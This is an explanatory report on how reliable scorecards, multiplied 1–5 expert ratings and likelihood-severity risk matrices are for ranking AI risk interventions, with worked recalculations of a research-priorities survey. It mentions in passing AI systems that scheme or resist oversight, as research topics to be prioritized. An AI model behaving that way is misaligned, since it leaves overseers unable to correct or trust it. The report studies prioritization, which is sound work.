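# How reliable are scorecard methods for prioritizing AI risk interventions?

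## What is a scorecard method, and who uses one for AI risk?

A scorecard method rates options on several criteria, or against several imagined futures, and turns the ratings into a ranking or shortlist. In work on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the options are interventions, which are actions meant to reduce the risk, such as a research programme, a rule or a safeguard. For example, a foundation might score grant proposals from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, or a ministry might mark draft measures red, amber or green.

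Funders and officials use scorecards because they have more proposals than money and very few records of what earlier proposals achieved. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a testing programme averted in the way a road agency can count crashes before and after it lowers a speed limit. For the gravest harms, even the starting probability is a matter of opinion. Funders and officials therefore rely on expert judgement, and a scorecard is a cheap way to collect and add up those judgements.

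The list of candidate interventions is long. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 widely discussed documents from governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They extracted 831 distinct mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, and sorted all but 16 into four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
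|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

These counts are only a rough measure of attention, because two long documents, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the UK government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries. Only nine entries concern model alignment, the technical work of making AI systems follow human values and intentions, and the authors caution that frequency need not reflect importance. They also did not assess how well any mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with the others, which a funder would most want to know. Rating every mitigation on two criteria takes 1,662 judgements,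 while comparing every mitigation with every other would take 344,865.

Some expert groups list priorities without ranking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Its overview for policymakers covers seven areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, and lists research directions in each without scoring or ranking them. The executive summary does single out three needs as critical after the past year's events: work on the growing number of misuse incidents, on the safety of models that anyone can download, and on AI systems that resist oversight. These needs form an upper tier, but a funder cannot tell from this whether to spend the next million dollars on screening orders for synthetic DNA or on adversarial tests of AI agents working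 in groups. According to the conclusion, the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritize the research. Experts can agree far more easily on whether a topic belongs on a list than on where it should rank. A funder who works from such a list still has to rank the topics, but does so without showing the method.

### Three forms of scorecard

The most common form rates each option on several criteria and combines the ratings into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

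V = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wn sn

Here s1 is the option's rating on criterion 1, w1 is the weight, the number that says how much criterion 1 counts in the total, and so on for n criteria. Some raters multiply the ratings instead. An invented example:

- A funder rates a treaty campaign 5 for importance and 1 for feasibility, and a reporting hotline 3 and 2.
- With equal weights of 0.5 the campaign wins by 3.0 to 2.5; if the funder multiplies, the hotline wins by 6 to 5.

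Adding the ratings lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a low rating on another, while multiplying them means that one very low rating makes the whole score low. Neither rule is wrong in general, but the funder has to choose one, and here that choice determines which option scores highest.

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell carries a priority level. Again invented:

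- An agency places AI-written phishing in "likely, minor" and an AI-assisted epidemic in "unlikely, catastrophic".
- Its grid labels "likely, minor" medium and "unlikely, catastrophic" high, so the epidemic comes first.

The remaining form is a table of options against scenarios, with a mark in each cell for how the option fares in that future:

- A licensing law for large AI models does well if AI advances fast and badly if progress stalls; a public incident database does fairly well in both cases.
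- A ministry that wants no bad mark in any column keeps the database and drops the law.

The weighted sum has the longest formal history. It belongs to multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of formal methods for comparing options on several criteria. The UK government's guidance note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* contains a worked example with four options and four criteria, each scored from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, Option A scores 85 and Option C 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, Option C scores 83 and Option A 82.5. This reversal also depends on one score. Option C has 80 on the first criterion in these tables but 40 in an earlier table of the same note, and with 40, Option A scores higher under both sets of weights.

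The same guidance recommends setting weights by swing weighting, in which participants ask how much the gap between the worst and best options on a criterion matters to them. Most people buying a family car care a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should carry little weight in the choice. A funder who declares that "importance counts for 60 per cent" has not considered how much the options differ in importance.

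The UK Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book 2026*, recommends against simple "weighting and scoring" because the practice lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. It accepts multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) with swing weights and an expert facilitator, but only for cutting a longlist down to a shortlist. The final choice then rests on an analysis of costs, benefits and risks. For the longlist, the manual prefers a rating table. Workshop participants mark each option red, amber or green against a set of success factors, discard the reds and record the reason for every mark, without adding up the ratings. AI funders can easily adopt this first stage. The second is harder because they often lack the numbers that a cost-benefit analysis needs, and they then have to base the whole decision on the scorecard.

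### What the numbers mean

Whether ratings can validly be added or multiplied depends on the type of scale they use. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the standard classification of scales, and three of its types are relevant to scorecards.

An ordinal scale gives only order. House number 40 is farther along the street than number 20, but you can't work out how much farther from the numbers. Answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are also ordinal, even when coded 1 to 5. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10; in Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as dollars, metres or deaths, has equal steps and a true zero. Twenty million dollars is twice ten million, and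 the ratio is the same after converting both amounts to another currency.

Mathematically, the types of scale differ in which relabellings preserve their information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only y = ax + b, and a ratio scale only y = ax, with a positive in both cases. If a permitted relabelling changes a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the choice of labels. Suppose two raters give Option A a 1 and a 5, and Option B a 3 and a 4, on an ordinal scale. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the top category is coded as 10 instead of 5, the order stays the same, but A now has the higher average, 5.5 against 3.5.

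The philosophical paper *On Measurement Scales* points out that researchers in psychology, sociology, economics and medicine routinely average ordinal ratings despite the textbook rule against it, and argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. The argument has some merit, because a rater who moves from 3 to 4 probably has in mind a step of about the same size as the step from 2 to 3, which rules out renumbering the categories with wildly unequal gaps. But the defence depends on that assumption, and it looks weakest for catastrophic risks, where one category may stand for dozens of deaths and the next for thousands.

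Some conclusions depend only on the order of the ratings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a strategy paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses its authors' judgement to rate broad courses of action Low, Mid or High on four risks. Three of its rows follow.

| Course of action | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
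| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |

The halt does at least as well as the threat of sabotage in every column, and the threat of sabotage does at least as well as the national project. Decision analysts call this dominance. The order stays the same under any positive weights and any numbers assigned to Low, Mid and High, as long as the numbers keep that sequence. The ranking therefore depends only on the twelve ratings and the choice of columns. The paper lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but ease of implementation is not a column. If it were, and the halt did worse on it than the others, the halt would no longer dominate them and its rank would depend on the weights.

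### Ranking risks, ranking interventions and grading companies

Spending on a smaller risk can prevent more loss than spending the same amount on the largest one. Suppose one programme would cut a risk with an expected loss of $100 billion by 1 per cent, and another programme of the same price would cut a risk with an expected loss of $20 billion by 25 per cent. The first would reduce expected losses by $1 billion and the second by $5 billion. A ranking of risks gives only the expected losses, so ranking interventions also requires estimates of how much each one would reduce its risk and what it costs.

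Documents that propose mitigations often don't state which risk each one addresses. Of the 13 documents in the evidence scan by Saeri and colleagues, seven state this explicitly, two leave it implicit and four don't map mitigations to risks. So even a perfect ranking of risks would leave many mitigations unranked.

This report doesn't cover scorecards that grade companies, which are a different kind. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, one of the 13 documents. Such grades show how developers behave, but they don't show which project to fund.

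Four documents apply the three forms to AI risk and together cover both tasks. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 105 areas of technical research for funders by multiplying ratings of importance and tractability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 risks, not interventions, using a Delphi study, in which 272 anonymous experts answered a survey in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. For *AI Preparedness*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published in April 2026, evaluators judged more than forty policy options for Europe against five scenarios and kept twenty. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, an essay from December 2024, compares three worldwide strategies according to how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

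### Four tests of reliability

A reader who meets a ranking of this kind can put four questions to it.

1. Would other raters give the same ranking? A second panel of similar expertise provides the check. If the top five entries change with the panel, the ranking mostly records who took part.

2. Does the ranking survive arbitrary choices of scale and wording? Somebody decided to use five steps and not seven, to ask about a two-year horizon and not ten, and to enter "evaluations" as one option or as four. None of these decisions changes what an intervention would achieve, so none of them should change the winner.

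3. Does the score track the quantity it stands for? Researchers use the word validity for this; Casper and Mindermann define it as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms heavy every morning gives the same answer to everyone, in pounds or in kilograms, and the answer is wrong. A rating for "importance" should rise with the harm that the intervention would prevent. Checking that requires some separate measure of harm prevented, which AI funders rarely have, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields.

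4. Do decisions made with the scorecard turn out better? An accurate ranking adds nothing if the funder would have backed the same projects anyway, and a crude one may still help if it forces a committee to discuss an option it had ignored. Only a comparison with the choices that similar funders make by other means, such as open discussion or a lottery among the plausible proposals, can settle the matter.

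## Can ratings from 1 to 5 be multiplied into a ranking?

O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas of technical research by multiplying their average ratings for importance and tractability (how much progress a given amount of money would buy). Their survey, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in May 2025, is a good test of this method because they reported the averages for every ranked area and the number of raters behind each one.

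The survey went to 515 researchers, most of whom had published in at least one of the 105 areas it covered, and 53 replied. Each respondent picked one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise, such as robustness or privacy, and rated the areas in those categories. This produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Both scales run from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". An area's "promise" is its mean importance times its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25.

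| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of new abilities as models scale | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | CBRN evaluations (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers) | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Deception evaluations, including scheming and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
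| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

Twenty-nine areas have no rank because two or fewer people rated them on one of the questions. They include every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Privacy research, for example, is missing from the 76 ranked areas because too few people rated it, not because it was rated low.

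O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many, and they warn that coverage was uneven. They note that newer developments such as reasoning models had already raised new problems by the time they published, and that respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list. Still, the table gives scores to two decimal places and ranks from 1 to 76, and a funder in a hurry will read the ranks without these caveats.

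### Changing the labels

The survey answer "strongly disagree" does not have to be scored as 1. Scoring the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 reflects the same opinions and keeps the steps equal, but it changes the ranking of some areas, including "mechanistic understanding", the study of how language models reason and where their reasoning fails.

| Area | Means, coded 1–5 | Product | Means, coded 0–4 | Product |
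|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding | 5.00 and 3.50 | 17.5 | 4.00 and 2.50 | 10.0 |
| Evaluation methodology | 4.14 and 4.20 | 17.4 | 3.14 and 3.20 | 10.06 |

The reason is visible in the algebra. With I for importance and T for tractability,

(I − 1)(T − 1) = IT − (I + T) + 1

so the recoding subtracts the sum of the two ratings from their product and adds 1. Of two areas with the same product, the one with more uneven ratings has the larger sum and loses more. Mechanistic understanding loses 7.50 and evaluation methodology 7.34, which is enough to swap them.

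In this survey, recoding the ratings from 1–5 to 0–4 changes little near the top of the ranking. The first eleven places stay the same, and mechanistic understanding drops from 12th to 14th. Further down, "access control and interface hardening", which protects AI models from theft and tampering, drops from 44th to 48th. The top areas keep their places only because most of them score well on both questions. On the 1–5 coding, an area that everyone rates as unimportant and easy scores 1 × 5 = 5, which beats an area with 2 on both questions (2 × 2 = 4). On the 0–4 coding, the same two areas score 0 and 1, so their order reverses.

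Multiplication works worse with other codings of the same five categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several that practitioners use, including −2 to 2. Under that coding, an area rated "strongly disagree" on both questions scores −2 × −2 = 4, the same as an area rated "strongly agree" on both.

Multiplying ratings into a ranking requires a scale with a true zero, because the order of the products can depend on where the scale starts. Converting dollars to cents multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the order unchanged. Adding 1 to every rating can change the order by favouring uneven pairs. Ratings of 1 and 4 tie with ratings of 2 and 2, for example, but after the addition their products are 10 and 9. Sums avoid this problem because the same shift changes every area's total by 2 points. The survey's questions probably don't establish a true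 zero, since someone who strongly disagrees that an area would "significantly" reduce severe harm may think it would do a little or nothing at all.

So far the steps between answers have been equal, but unequal steps can change the ranking. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 workshop participants to rate 68 security projects from 1 to 5 for importance, then replaced the five numbers with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the participants' scoring guide. With the new numbers, a project with two 5s and two 2s averages 50 and a project with four 4s averages 10. The second project ranks higher on the original numbers, averaging 4.0 against 3.5.

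Applying the same labels to the importance ratings in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues changes its ranking. Mechanistic understanding had three 5s, which now average 100, so its score becomes 100 × 3.50 = 350. CBRN evaluations had two 5s and a 4, which average 70, for a score of 303. Mechanistic understanding rises from 12th place to second, although no respondent has changed an answer and the labels are still in the same order. The new ranking is no better than the old one, because these labels fit the wording of a different questionnaire. But the change shows that the old ranking depends on the assumption that "agree" lies halfway between "neutral" and "strongly agree".

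The textbook rule against averaging ordinal ratings still has defenders, including *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into how people use computers. But few results could meet such a strict standard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that some relabelling can reverse virtually every finding from such scales. It therefore looks for the mildest relabelling that would reverse a result, and gathers data on how people use the scales. That approach seems more useful, but it doesn't make the order of mechanistic understanding and evaluation methodology reliable, because a shift of one point reverses it.

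A simple way to avoid the problem of labels is to report the share of raters who answered "agree" or "strongly agree" to both questions. That share stays the same whatever numbers are assigned to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues described a similar criterion, saying that their list of the 15 most promising areas required a mean of at least 4 on each question. But the printed list includes mechanistic understanding, with 3.50 for tractability, and an area on interactions among AI agents, with 3.86.

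### Changing a rater

The top-ranked area, "emergence", concerns forecasts of the new abilities that AI models gain as they grow. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and ranked third. With a 3 instead, it would have scored 18.42 and ranked sixth. If one of them had skipped the question, the area would not have been ranked.

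Averages from few people swing more than averages from many. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, is

standard error = σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) and n is the number of raters. Wainer, in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, gave that title to this rule, which the mathematician Abraham de Moivre worked out in 1730, because ignorance of it has proved so costly. North Carolina once rewarded schools for raising their test scores. The smallest tenth of schools won the highest honours 27 per cent of the time and the largest tenth about 1 per cent, but the worst results also came from small schools.

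The survey has a similar pattern. Nine ranked areas had only three ratings on at least one question, and all nine finished in the top 12 or the bottom nine. This could be due to chance, but four of the nine belong to the theory of deep learning, which respondents may really consider a poor way to prevent disasters. Three others, including emergence and mechanistic understanding, belong to a single category, so the same few people probably determined their ranks.

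Published measures of spread would help to separate chance from opinion, but the survey's appendix gives them for only 15 areas, and none of the top three is among them. It prints variances, which are squared standard deviations. From these a reader can work out roughly how uncertain a promise score is:

variance of score ≈ T² × var(I)/n + I² × var(T)/n

with the number of raters for each question as its n. For oversight of AI agents, this gives 4.22² × 0.50/9 + 4.67² × 0.44/9, or about 2.06. The square root is 1.4, and a 95 per cent margin is about twice that. The last column of the table below converts each margin into ranks, holding all other areas at their printed scores.

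| Area | Promise | 95% margin | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | ± 2.8 | 1 to 16 |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 18.59 | ± 1.6 | 3 to 16 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | ± 2.0 | 5 to 25 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 13.06 | ± 4.9 | 11 to 71 |
| Causal incentives | 8.41 | ± 3.5 | 53 to 75 |

These margins are, if anything, too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the respondents are a random sample of experts and leaves out both the uncertainty about the other areas and any tendency of the same person to rate high on both questions. They still show which gaps are meaningful. Detecting latent capabilities (hidden abilities that a model doesn't reveal in tests) leads causal incentives, a branch of theory, by 10.2 points, with a margin of about 3.8 on that difference. Oversight of agents leads evaluation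 methodology by only 2.3 points, with a margin of about 3.5, so their order could easily be due to chance. The formula breaks down for emergence because three identical answers have a variance of zero, which would imply that its importance is known exactly.

Ranks are often uncertain even with far better data. *csranks* (2024), a paper on statistical software for rankings, ranks countries by their mathematics scores in PISA, the international school tests. The United Kingdom came 13th in 2018, but its true place could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

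The standard formula for the number of raters needed is n = (1.96σ/L)², where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and L is the precision wanted. In *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) applied it to grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which used a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed a standard deviation of 1, which they had found when students rated proposals for short films. On that assumption, four reviewers are enough to separate whole points, but a precision of 0.1 takes 384 reviewers and 0.01 takes more than 38,000. Among five film proposals with nearly equal averages, some that ranked well with fewer than ten reviewers ended up near the bottom with more than thirty.

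In the AI survey, the second and third areas differ by 0.08 in importance. If opinions on them vary as much as opinions on agent oversight, telling them apart would take about 280 raters per area. The survey had three for one and four for the other. There may not be 280 specialists in either subject, so it is more practical not to ask for such fine distinctions.

The security workshop had more raters per project, but converting their 1–5 ratings to a wider scale also increased the disagreement between them. With at most 14 raters and standard deviations above 42 on the new scale, the average for each of the ten most important projects has a standard error of at least 11 points. The first-place project scored 46.89 and the tenth 35.20, a difference of less than 12 points. Gekker and colleagues recognize the problem and use colour to show disagreement, but they calculate the colour from the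 original ratings, so it understates the disagreement in the scores that determined the order.

### Raters who choose their own fields

Different people rated different areas, so each average reflects both the area and how the people who chose to rate it use the scale. If cybersecurity specialists reserve "strongly agree" for near-certainties and evaluation researchers use it freely, evaluation will score higher even if both groups expect the same benefits. Adding more raters from each group would make the averages more precise but would not remove this difference.

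Researchers may have rated their own subjects too highly. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous, but their results offer some evidence against a general bias. The four areas of deep-learning theory came 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th, even though the people who rated them had chosen that category as a match for their expertise. Self-interest may still have raised the ratings of other areas, particularly where respondents hoped that the results would guide funders, as the survey's introduction had told them.

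A better design would have some respondents rate areas from every category, so that analysts could compare strict and generous panels on the same areas. The security workshop did roughly this by asking the whole group to rate every project, though participants could skip some. The drawback is that many raters then judge work outside their specialty. An easier improvement, suggested in the survey paper, is to ask respondents for their areas of expertise and include the answers in the analysis.

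The tractability question specifies $10 million over two years, and this wording also has a large effect on the ranking. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance, level with deception evaluations and behind only two areas in the survey, but it came 44th because its tractability was 2.75. Securing the supply chain of AI hardware and software scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. Both jobs involve specialized hardware and changes across whole data centres, so $10 million would cover little of the work. The ratings don't show what $200 million over five years would do. If access control scored 4.25 for tractability at that scale, its promise would be 20.19, equal to that of the third-placed area.

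O'Brien and colleagues chose a budget of about $10 million per area because it suits decisions that funders face now, and they list the important but expensive areas separately as long-term opportunities. A government with a large budget should start from the list of long-term opportunities. The main ranking is for a funder with about $10 million to spend on one area, and someone with a different budget can't correct it by changing a weight, because nobody rated tractability at any other amount.

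### When multiplication is sound

The habit of multiplying importance by tractability comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Its usual formula has a third factor, neglectedness, which is higher when a problem receives fewer resources. The careers charity behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* developed a version in which the factors are quantities with units:

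- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" between the first two and "% increase in resources" between the last two, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the quantity a funder wants.

In a hypothetical case, the world spends $20 million a year on a problem, so an extra $1 million raises spending by 5 per cent. Each 1 per cent increase in spending solves 0.04 per cent of the problem, and each 1 per cent solved prevents $500 million in losses. The extra $1 million solves 0.2 per cent of the problem and prevents $100 million in losses. If the world already spent $200 million a year, the same $1 million would raise spending by only 0.5 per cent and prevent $10 million in losses. These quantities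 can be multiplied meaningfully because each has a true zero.

80,000 Hours converts these quantities into points on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point increase means a tenfold increase in the quantity. It then adds the points, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying the points would be a mistake, because it can rank equally good problems differently. For example, a problem with 4 and 4 points is as good as one with 2 and 6, since both add up to 8, but their products are 16 and 12. With addition, the choice of zero point also doesn't affect the ranking, because moving it changes every total by the same amount.

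The two questions in the AI survey have nearly the right structure for multiplication. Respondents rated importance by the benefit of solving an area completely, and tractability by the progress that $10 million would buy. That progress already depends on how much others are spending, so a separate neglectedness rating would count their spending twice. If respondents had estimated the losses a complete solution would prevent and the percentage of the area $10 million would solve, instead of giving ratings, the product would be the losses prevented by $10 million.

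They gave degrees of agreement instead, and those don't measure amounts. Consider two invented areas:

- Solving Area A would prevent $100 billion in expected losses, and $10 million would solve 5 per cent of it, for a benefit of $5 billion.
- Solving Area B would prevent $20 billion, and $10 million would solve 10 per cent, for a benefit of $2 billion.

Both areas meet the survey's $10 billion threshold for severe harm, so a rater may well answer "strongly agree" on importance for each. On tractability, the rater chooses "agree" for A and "strongly agree" for B. The products are 20 for A and 25 for B, so B ranks first even though its benefit is less than half of A's. Because the importance scale stops at 5, the rater cannot record that one problem is five times as large as another. The products of two ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most a factor of 25. By contrast, 80,000 Hours puts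 spending on global health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, which is a difference of more than 1,000 times on neglectedness alone.

Gekker and colleagues kept more of the formula. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing average importance by average effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. Seven other experts rated the effort. The "plus one" counts the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit. Confidential computing, which protects data and model weights inside secure hardware while they are in use, ranks fourth for importance with 42.73 but scores only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security documents scores just 8.75 for importance but 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, the highest of all.

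It is plausible that the website scores higher than secure hardware, since it is much easier to build, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is harder to believe. The rule counts competing projects equally, whatever their size, and assumes that a new project adds no more than an average share. It also relies on the stretched importance labels. The calculation is set up as good done per unit of effort, but a funder can't interpret the resulting 2.29 as an actual amount.

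Proper units don't guarantee accuracy either. Estimating the percentage of a problem that a grant will solve is hard, and errors in three factors compound when the factors are multiplied. 80,000 Hours are reasonably confident in a comparison only when two problems differ by four points or more (a factor of 100), and they treat a gap of three or less as a close call. Real quantities are still useful because others can challenge them. Somebody who doubts that $10 million would solve 5 per cent of a problem can say why and put in 1 per cent, but would find little to dispute in an answer of "agree".

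### Broad groups instead of ranks

The best defence of the survey is that funders should ignore the individual ranks and look at broad groups. O'Brien and colleagues take this approach in the abstract of the conference version, where they highlight early warning and monitoring, specific tests of dangerous capabilities, research on scaling and oversight of AI agents, without ranking them.

This defence holds up fairly well against the label and sampling tests. Four areas on evaluation methods had 14 to 16 raters each and scored between 15.45 and 18.59. Six areas in theoretical foundations and provable safety, a field that seeks mathematical guarantees, had 10 to 12 raters each and scored between 8.04 and 13.06. If the answers are coded from 0 to 4, the ranges become 8.59 to 10.97 and 3.35 to 6.81 respectively, which still don't overlap, and no single respondent could close the gap.

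Differences between panels could still explain the gap. On average, the evaluation areas score about 0.6 points higher for importance and a full point higher for tractability. Rating habits could account for all of that only if the theorists were much harsher judges than the evaluation researchers. It seems more likely that the theorists doubt what $10 million can achieve in two years. If so, the gap is real for that budget and may shrink for a longer programme.

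Research on grant review also suggests that a rough sorting can be reliable when exact ranks are not. In *Menage a Quoi*, Snell (2015) used 100 applications for Canadian research fellowships, each with nine independent scores, to simulate 10,000 competitions with different numbers of reviewers. Five reviewers per application was a practical optimum, because adding more improved consistency only a little. Luck mattered most for applications in the middle. But when only the top 5 or 15 per cent were funded, no application had a 95 per cent chance of success, while most almost never won. Picking five areas out of 76 is similarly selective. Forty-two of the ranked areas have at least five ratings on both questions, but only one of the top five does, so the survey is better suited to ruling out weak candidates than to choosing winners.

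Agreement between separate panels is stronger evidence than a high score from one of them. The survey and the security workshop both rated confidential computing as important but hard to advance, even though they used different questions, labels and formulas, and their experts came from different professions. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by one of the organizations behind the workshop, says that many of the most important security priorities are among the hardest to carry out. A funder can reasonably conclude that confidential computing needs a large, long-term budget. Neither exercise can settle whether it deserves 4th place, its rank for importance in the workshop, or 23rd, its rank for promise in the survey.

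## Do likelihood and severity ratings put risks in the right order?

A risk matrix also combines two ratings, but its users look up a priority level in a grid instead of multiplying numbers. Armed forces, highway agencies, hospitals and water suppliers use such grids to decide which hazards to deal with first. They usually want the levels to follow expected harm:

risk = likelihood × severity

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that grids of likelihood and severity ratings can wrongly rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a hazard with a 10 per cent chance of killing 50 people has a risk of 5 expected deaths, and one with a 50 per cent chance of killing 4 people has a risk of 2, but a grid can rank the second higher.

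Krisper retells an example from Cox's work, based on a US military standard, in which the grid gives a higher risk rating to the fuel leak that loses less fuel. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. A one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk, while a ten-pound spill is serious enough to make the second a high risk. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The ratings don't reflect this because the top frequency category includes both a weekly event and one that happens 840 times a week.

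Cox calls this loss of information range compression. It also leaves grids with poor resolution, meaning they can't separate many pairs of hazards. Cox says a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs.

A four-cell grid shows why the figure is so low. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid splits each at 0.5.

| Likelihood and severity | Priority | Possible risk |
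|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.5 | Low | 0 to 0.25 |
| One below, one above | Medium | 0 to 0.5 |
| Both above 0.5 | High | 0.25 to 1 |

A high-priority hazard always has a larger risk than a low-priority one, but a medium-priority hazard can have a smaller risk than a low-priority one. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight consists of a low-priority and a high-priority hazard. The hazards in every other pair either have the same priority level or could be ranked in the wrong order.

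The grid still does better than guessing in this case. If its users toss a coin whenever two hazards share a level, they will order about 76 per cent of pairs correctly. That result depends on the even spread, under which a hazard's likelihood does not help predict its severity.

### When the grid ranks backwards

Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe ones tend to be less likely. The proof uses the same four-cell grid and a set of hazards that lie on a straight line. With one choice of line, the relationship is

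likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium priority because its likelihood is above 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.375 each gets a low priority because neither number reaches 0.5, yet its risk is more than twice as large.

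The same thing happens all along the line. With s for severity, the risk is s × (0.75 − s). It peaks at s = 0.375, in the middle of the low cell, falls to 0.125 at both edges of that cell, and keeps falling in the medium cells. Every hazard in the low cell therefore has a higher risk than every hazard in the medium cells, so the grid ranks the two groups in reverse order.

If the severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, one third of the hazards are low and two thirds are medium. Four in nine pairs then contain one low and one medium hazard, and the grid puts all of these in the wrong order. The other five in nine pairs share a level, so a coin toss orders half of them correctly. Overall, the grid's users order 28 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed a coin for every pair. This is why Cox calls such grids "worse than useless".

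A negative correlation doesn't always have this effect. If likelihood equals 1.25 − severity instead, the hazards in the middle of the line have both numbers above 0.5 and land in the high cell. They also have the largest risks, so the grid never puts a smaller risk in a higher category. The ranking goes wrong when hazards with two moderate ratings have the largest risks but neither rating is high enough to put them in a higher category.

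There are good reasons to expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that risk management has already made many of the most serious hazards rare. Lists of hazards also tend to omit those that are both improbable and trivial. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) notes that the pattern is common in assessments of terrorism, where the least likely attacks would do the most harm. A list of AI risks that runs from everyday chatbot errors to engineered epidemics probably follows the same pattern.

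### Where a rare catastrophe belongs

Cox also worked out which grids avoid the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the three conditions:

- Every hazard in the top category must have a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom category.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top.
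- Cells that cover similar risks should have the same colour, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with equal steps meets all three conditions. Every cell in the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-severity column is green (low priority), the cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

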